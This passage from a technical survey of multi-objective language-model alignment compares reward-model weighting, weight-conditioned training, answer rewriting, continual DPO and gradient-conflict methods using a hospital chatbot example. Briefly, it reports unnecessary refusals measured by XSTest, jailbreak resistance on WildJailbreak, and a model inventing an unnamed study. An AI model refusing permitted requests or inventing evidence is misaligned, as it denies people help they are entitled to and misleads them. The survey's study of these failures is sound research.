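This would take four short regressions and no further training of the policy. It would also work for a reward that is not a weighted sum of the robot's features, as long as the log contains whatever the noise depends on. The procedure is an inference from how PolicyGradEx works. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the routed-ensemble paper reports a forecast for an objective that the starting policy had not trained on.

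Such a forecast would have weaknesses that the published tests could not reveal. A robot that has finished training on speed and battery with equal weights is at a stationary point, so a small step towards quietness seems to leave their combined return unchanged. The regression would predict a drop in return for a larger step, but that prediction would come from the shape of the logistic loss and might have little to do with the actual drop. The forecast could still show whether quieter driving saves battery but reduces speed.

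Quiet driving may also be too far from the current policy. The straight-line approximation is reasonable for small changes, but a robot that has always hurried may need large ones. In a navigation experiment in the appendix, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on goals anywhere on a circle. Agents trained on goals from only part of the circle failed to adapt to the rest. A policy like that could not get close to the behaviour the forecast was meant to evaluate.

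Researchers could test this directly on Meta-World by training the starting policy on nine of the ten tasks, labeling its stored steps with the tenth task's reward, and predicting how the nine would rank by performance lost when the tenth is added. They could then train the tenth task with each of the others and compare the actual ranking with the predicted one and the one from gradient cosine. Because the Meta-World tasks also differ in dynamics, a simulated robot with several rewards in one unchanged environment would be closer to the hospital's problem.

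## Adding objectives to language models

Suppose the hospital also has a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Its makers trained it to be helpful and harmless, and the staff now want it to use plain language too. For a language model, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually comes once the answer is complete. To add the new objective, the hospital needs a way to score or describe plainness, and a model that responds to the score or description. It doesn't need a new sensor, because plainness can be judged from the answer itself.

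### One reward model for each objective

Developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer is better on each objective. They then train a separate reward model on each objective's labels, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes. The reward model r_i gives every answer a score, and training fits the scores so that

P(answer 1 beats answer 2 on objective i) = σ(r_i(answer 1) − r_i(answer 2))

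where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) gives the example of LLaMA-2 Chat, whose developers balanced two reward models during training.

Reinforcement learning then maximises a weighted sum of the scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the reward models score three possible answers:

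| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | 80% on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Short answer with a warning | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Training with equal weights on the objectives makes the short answer more likely. A pharmacist who would rather have the full details can't get them by changing the weights, because the finished model doesn't take weights as an input. *MetaAlign*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, calls this static alignment. Developers could train a separate model for every weighting, but Lee, Cho and Park (2026) consider that far too expensive for large models in *Which Preferences to Train On?* The cheaper methods differ in whether people can change the weights, the user or the list of objectives after training.

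### New weights

One shortcut is to train a model for each objective and average the models' parameters in proportion to the objectives' weights. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* that this may fail when the objectives compete. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, instead trains one model on prompts that begin with the weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

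The best training weights depend on the objectives. In Lee and colleagues' tests, mostly balanced weights were enough for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they collapsed the front for helpfulness and humour, and weights near the extremes restored it. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting its training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst. It took about nine GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a model for each weighting.

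*One Model, Many Goals*, listed on the ICLR 2026 conference site, argues that training on one weighting of the objectives per update makes a model less responsive to the weights, because the gradients for different weightings interfere. Its method, MERIDIAN, treats each weighting as a separate task. It trains a copy of the model on each one, then combines the copies with a Reptile-style update. After training, the model's parameters stay fixed and only the objective weights change.

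Averaging the copies need not cancel out what they learned. For example, suppose the model's caution is a + bw, where w is the weight on harmlessness, and the best caution is −1 at w = 0 and +1 at w = 1. Starting from a = b = 0, the copy trained at w = 0 moves to (−1, 0) and the copy trained at w = 1 moves to (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (−0.25, 0.25), so caution already rises with w. Repeated rounds lead to a = −1 and b = 2, which gives the best caution at both weights. Ordinary joint training would reach the same values, so in a case this simple, separate inner training changes only the steps taken to reach them.

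MERIDIAN also uses a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarisation, intended to reach trade-offs that weighted sums miss. Lu and colleagues' theorem implies that weighted sums can in principle reach the whole front for stochastic policies, which include language models that sample their tokens. Any benefit from Chebyshev scalarisation here therefore probably comes from easier training. The paper reports denser coverage of the front, better results at extreme weights and higher performance on unseen preferences. The unseen preferences are new weights on the same objectives, although the paper's motivation includes constraints that change over time.

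Users may not know which weights suit a question. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, train a small network to choose them from the prompt, so that a question about medicines might get more weight on harmlessness than a request for a joke. Each round of their method, MEAL, has four steps:

1. The small network reads a prompt and outputs preference weights.
2. The language model writes answers under those weights, and the reward models score them.
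3. The algorithm keeps the best-scoring 70 per cent and trains the language model to reproduce them.
4. It adjusts the small network so that its weights make those answers more probable, while pulling the weights towards reference values computed from the answers' scores.

An answer that scores 1 for harmlessness and 0.5 for helpfulness gives reference weights of 0.73 and 0.27. These weights describe what the answer achieved, which may differ from what the patient needed. Xu and colleagues got worse results when they took the training weights directly from the scores than when they used random weights. Bonin and colleagues found a similar problem when they relabelled robot data with the trade-offs the agent had achieved.

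MEAL has fairly coarse control over an answer. It turns the weights into a vector and adds this to the language model's last hidden state just before the model picks each token. The vector depends only on the weights, so it changes a given token's score by the same amount at every position, which could, for example, make apologies more common throughout an answer. The effect can still be large, because early tokens influence later ones.

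On 2,000 test prompts, MEAL achieved better trade-offs than the methods it was compared with, both between helpfulness and harmlessness and between helpfulness and humour. On one pair of summary-quality scores, it did about as well as parameter averaging. These tests varied the weights directly, so they show that the language model responds to the weights, but they don't test whether the small network chooses them well.

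A short list of objectives can leave out accuracy, as one of the paper's examples shows. When asked whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful, the model with all its weight on helpfulness answered that an unnamed study had found them twice as likely to have affairs. Neither helpfulness nor harmlessness specifically rewards evidence. Adding accuracy as an objective would require another reward model, an extra output for the small network and more training.

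### New users

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, adapt the reward model to each user instead of adapting the language model. A user's reward is a weighted sum of two base functions that all users share:

r(answer) = w₁φ₁(answer) + w₂φ₂(answer)

A version of MAML learns the base functions and the starting weights. The inner loop changes only the weights, using a few of each user's choices between answers. The outer loop improves the starting weights and the base functions, with extra emphasis on users whose choices are hard to predict.

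Suppose the starting weights are (0.5, 0.5), and a new user prefers an answer whose base scores differ from the other's by (1, −2). The preferred answer's weighted score is 0.5 lower than the other's, so the model gives it a 38 per cent chance of being preferred. One gradient step of size 0.5 changes the weights to (0.81, −0.12) and raises that chance to 74 per cent. The weights can be negative, as with successor features.

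This covers a new reward only if the existing representation can express it. For example, it doesn't cover a preference for metric units if neither base function responds to units.

The gains were small. On PRISM, a dataset with 1,287 users after filtering, the method predicted 65.2 per cent of unseen users' choices, against 64.5 per cent for the best rival. On Reddit summaries, with 50 choices from each new user, it reached 69.6 to 69.8 per cent, about one point more than the best rival. Part of that lead came from a newer pretrained reward model; with the older one that most rivals used, the lead was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

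For unseen PRISM users, the method was more accurate than a single reward model for everyone only when it used meta-learning. Fitting each user separately instead lowered its accuracy from 64.9 to 63.1 per cent, below the single model's 64.2 per cent.

The hospital could generate several answers with the same language model and show each user the one that their own reward model ranks highest. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains a language model for this kind of use, so that methods applied while it answers can fit it to several different rewards without changing its parameters.

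### New objectives described in words

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu et al., 2024) presents the first method for aligning answers with objectives absent from training. MetaAligner, a different method from MEAL, leaves the chatbot unchanged and has a second model rewrite its answers. The second model receives the question, the chatbot's answer and a description of each objective.

The rewriter's training data come from ordinary pairs of answers. If answer 1 is more helpful and answer 2 is more harmless, the pair yields two examples. In one, the rewriter must make answer 2 more helpful, with answer 1 as the target. In the other, it must make answer 1 more harmless, with answer 2 as the target. If two answers tie on an objective, the rewriter is instructed to produce an equally good answer on that objective. Because the objectives vary from example to example, the rewriter has to use the list of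 objectives in each instruction.

To add plain language as an objective, the hospital would write one more description in the rewriter's prompt. The chatbot's parameters never change, so it could not forget anything, but every answer would take more computation.

Yang and colleagues trained rewriters with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied them to answers from ten models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4 judged whether the rewritten answers beat the datasets' reference answers. When the 7-billion-parameter rewriter revised answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2-Chat, the revised answers won 81 per cent of the time, averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Reinforcement learning on an equally weighted sum of rewards had a win rate of 64 per cent and used almost eight times as much computing time.

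Yang and colleagues tested new objectives on rewriters trained on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They added six descriptions one at a time: "specific", "factual", "readable", "fair", "repeat" and "length". The rewriters revised a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to 2,700 questions.

The 7-billion-parameter rewriter raised the win rate by 25 points on "specific", 14.5 on "factual" and 17.5 on "readable", and averaged 48.5 per cent across all six objectives. The 13-billion-parameter rewriter averaged 61.25 per cent, while the smallest one raised the win rate only a little on most of the new objectives.

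MetaAligner largely kept its gains on the four trained objectives as more objectives were added. But adding "fair" lowered the win rates on "readable" and "factual" with both larger rewriters. MetaAligner takes no preference weights, so an operator could respond only by rewording a description or removing an objective.

The six objectives may not have been entirely new to the rewriter. "Factual" is close to "truthful", which was in the training data. GPT-4 also both provided the preference labels for that dataset and judged the results, so the rewriter may have learned what kinds of answers GPT-4 tends to rate highly. That would raise its scores even on objectives not named in training.

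It's also unclear how much the special training helped. On the four trained objectives, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8 per cent when it revised its own answers, compared with 63.9 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter rewriter. The comparison did not include the six new objectives, on which a capable model might do equally well if the hospital described them in its prompt.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) also tests objectives absent from training, but without describing them to the model. It trains a small language model on mixtures of two of the 19 scores a reward model produces, then evaluates it on five scores, three of which were not used in training. This tests robustness to objectives the model isn't told about, whereas a hospital could describe what it wanted.

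### Learning objectives in sequence

If a description is not enough, the hospital can train the chatbot further, but this risks losing earlier objectives. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk with six preference datasets that arrive one after another, covering conversation, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness.

LifeAlign builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, compared with the starting model. If r is the resulting margin for one pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(r). LifeAlign multiplies this loss by (1 − σ(r))², so pairs the model has already learned have less influence.

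For a new pair, r is 0 and σ(r) is 0.5, so the factor is 0.25, although Li and colleagues describe it as close to 1. The gradient of the whole loss is about 60 per cent of DPO's for a new pair and about 3 per cent for a pair with σ(r) = 0.9, so the loss still concentrates on unlearned pairs, as intended. Each new round also includes some examples from earlier datasets, drawn from a buffer.

After each dataset, LifeAlign also edits the change in the model's parameters. It removes minor components as noise, then halves the part of the remaining change that lies along earlier changes and keeps the perpendicular part. If the earlier change was (1, 0), a new change of (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.3, 0.8). A new change of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.8), even though it reinforces the earlier one. PCGrad removes only opposing components.

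The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with another language model as judge. The last column shows backward transfer in points after the sixth dataset.

| Method | Final average score | Change on earlier datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay of stored examples | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Joint training on all six | 57.0 | – |

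Editing the parameter changes contributed most to LifeAlign's results. With this step and the ordinary loss, the model scored 55.6 and lost almost nothing on earlier datasets. With the new loss but without the editing step, it scored 51.8 and lost 4.5 points on those datasets. Results also varied by model. On Mistral, LifeAlign lost 1.7 points under the same judge.

Further training can in principle teach an objective that the old representation could not express, but a model that had already learned to follow instructions could probably represent the objectives in these datasets. The final score is also a single average, so it does not show how the model balanced harmlessness and helpfulness. Users cannot adjust that balance afterwards.

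### When the gradients oppose each other

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, deal with conflict during training. In their dataset of Reddit summaries, the better summary was also the longer one in 60 per cent of pairs, so quality and conciseness called for opposite choices. Their method, RACO, gives each objective its own DPO loss and works out each update as follows:

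1. It adds up the objectives' gradients, multiplied by the preference weights.
2. It looks for a mixture of the gradients that the weighted sum serves badly, and adds a correction in that direction. The correction's length is a fixed fraction c of the weighted sum's.
3. Before adding the correction, it caps each objective's share of the mixture at its preference weight, so that a minor objective does not dominate.

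Suppose the directions that improve helpfulness and harmlessness are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted sum is (0.68, 0.16), and a small step along it makes the model less harmless. With c = 0.4, the correction points in the harmlessness direction, and the update becomes (0.51, 0.38). This update still improves helpfulness and barely changes harmlessness.

The cap has no effect in this example because the algorithm then rescales the correction to its full length. The cap matters when the correction mixes both gradients. For example, it would change shares of 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.2, which become 60 and 40 per cent after rescaling.

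RACO suits added objectives better than the conflict-avoidant update, which can get stuck at a point that is stationary for the old objectives. RACO still moves from such a point because its weighted sum includes the new objective's gradient and its correction is too short to cancel it. However, Chen and colleagues did not test adding objectives. All their objectives were present from the start, and each weighting needed its own training run.

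RACO provably approaches stationary points of the ordinary weighted loss, so in theory it changes the path of optimization more than the kind of solution reached. In practice, on Qwen3-4B with unequal weights, the rival methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. On safety questions with equal weights, GPT-5.1 chose RACO's answers in 47 to 71 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method.

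### Following a description and optimising a reward

| Method | What changes | Main measures of success | Objective absent from earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERIDIAN | Weights | Coverage of the front and performance at new weights | No |
| MEAL | Weights | Average reward-model scores | No |
| Meta reward modelling (Cai and colleagues) | User | Share of a user's choices predicted correctly | No |
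| MetaAligner | List of objectives | Share of answers that GPT-4 prefers to a reference | Yes, from a description |
| LifeAlign | Preference dataset | Overlap with reference answers, and a language model's scores | Yes, with further training |
| RACO | Nothing after training | Probabilities of preferred answers, reward scores and win rates | No |

These measures test different abilities. Predicting a user's choices does not require writing an answer. MEAL's reward models both guide its training and score the results, so their errors may inflate its scores. RACO's main measure for conciseness checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the shorter of two given summaries, but a model that does so could still write long ones. Kong and colleagues propose a common benchmark with eight criteria. One is the effort needed to add preferences and objectives, which they would assess only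 qualitatively.

This evidence doesn't show whether a model that follows a description of an objective does as well on it as a model that has optimised the corresponding reward. MetaAligner generally did better on its trained objectives than on the new ones, but a new objective such as fairness may be harder to achieve than a trained one such as helpfulness. A proper comparison would test both approaches on the same objective.

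*PolicyAlign* (2026) comes closer to that comparison, for safety. It includes one version of a small Llama model that uses in-context learning, which changes the prompt but not the parameters, and several that were trained further. The figures below compare the in-context version with one trained by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Original model | In-context learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
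| StrongReject, harmful requests (lower is better) | 4.15 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| WildJailbreak, attempts to get round safeguards (lower is better) | 38.6 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| XSTest, unnecessary refusals (higher is better) | 92.0 | 68.8 | 79.4 |

In-context learning was at least as good as training on direct requests, but it was much worse at resisting attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and seems to have caused more unnecessary refusals. This is probably because a prompt can call up what a model already knows about safety, while training gives it practice on cases where that knowledge is easy to misapply. This model was already familiar with safety as an objective, so the gap could be larger for a new one.

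Optimising a reward also has a weakness, because the model learns whatever the reward model scores highly. If the hospital's plainness score mostly rewarded short sentences, the chatbot might learn to write choppy answers that patients still couldn't follow. A chatbot given a description of the objective would at least draw on the ordinary meaning of "plain". MetaAligner's results improved with larger rewriters, and current models are far more capable than the ones it used, so descriptions of familiar objectives probably work better now.

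A description of a new objective still doesn't specify how much of the other objectives to give up for it. MAESTRO's model can respond to "80% harmless" because training tied that phrase to a specific weighting of two rewards. A chatbot never trained on a reward for plainness would have to infer the weighting meant by "20% plain".
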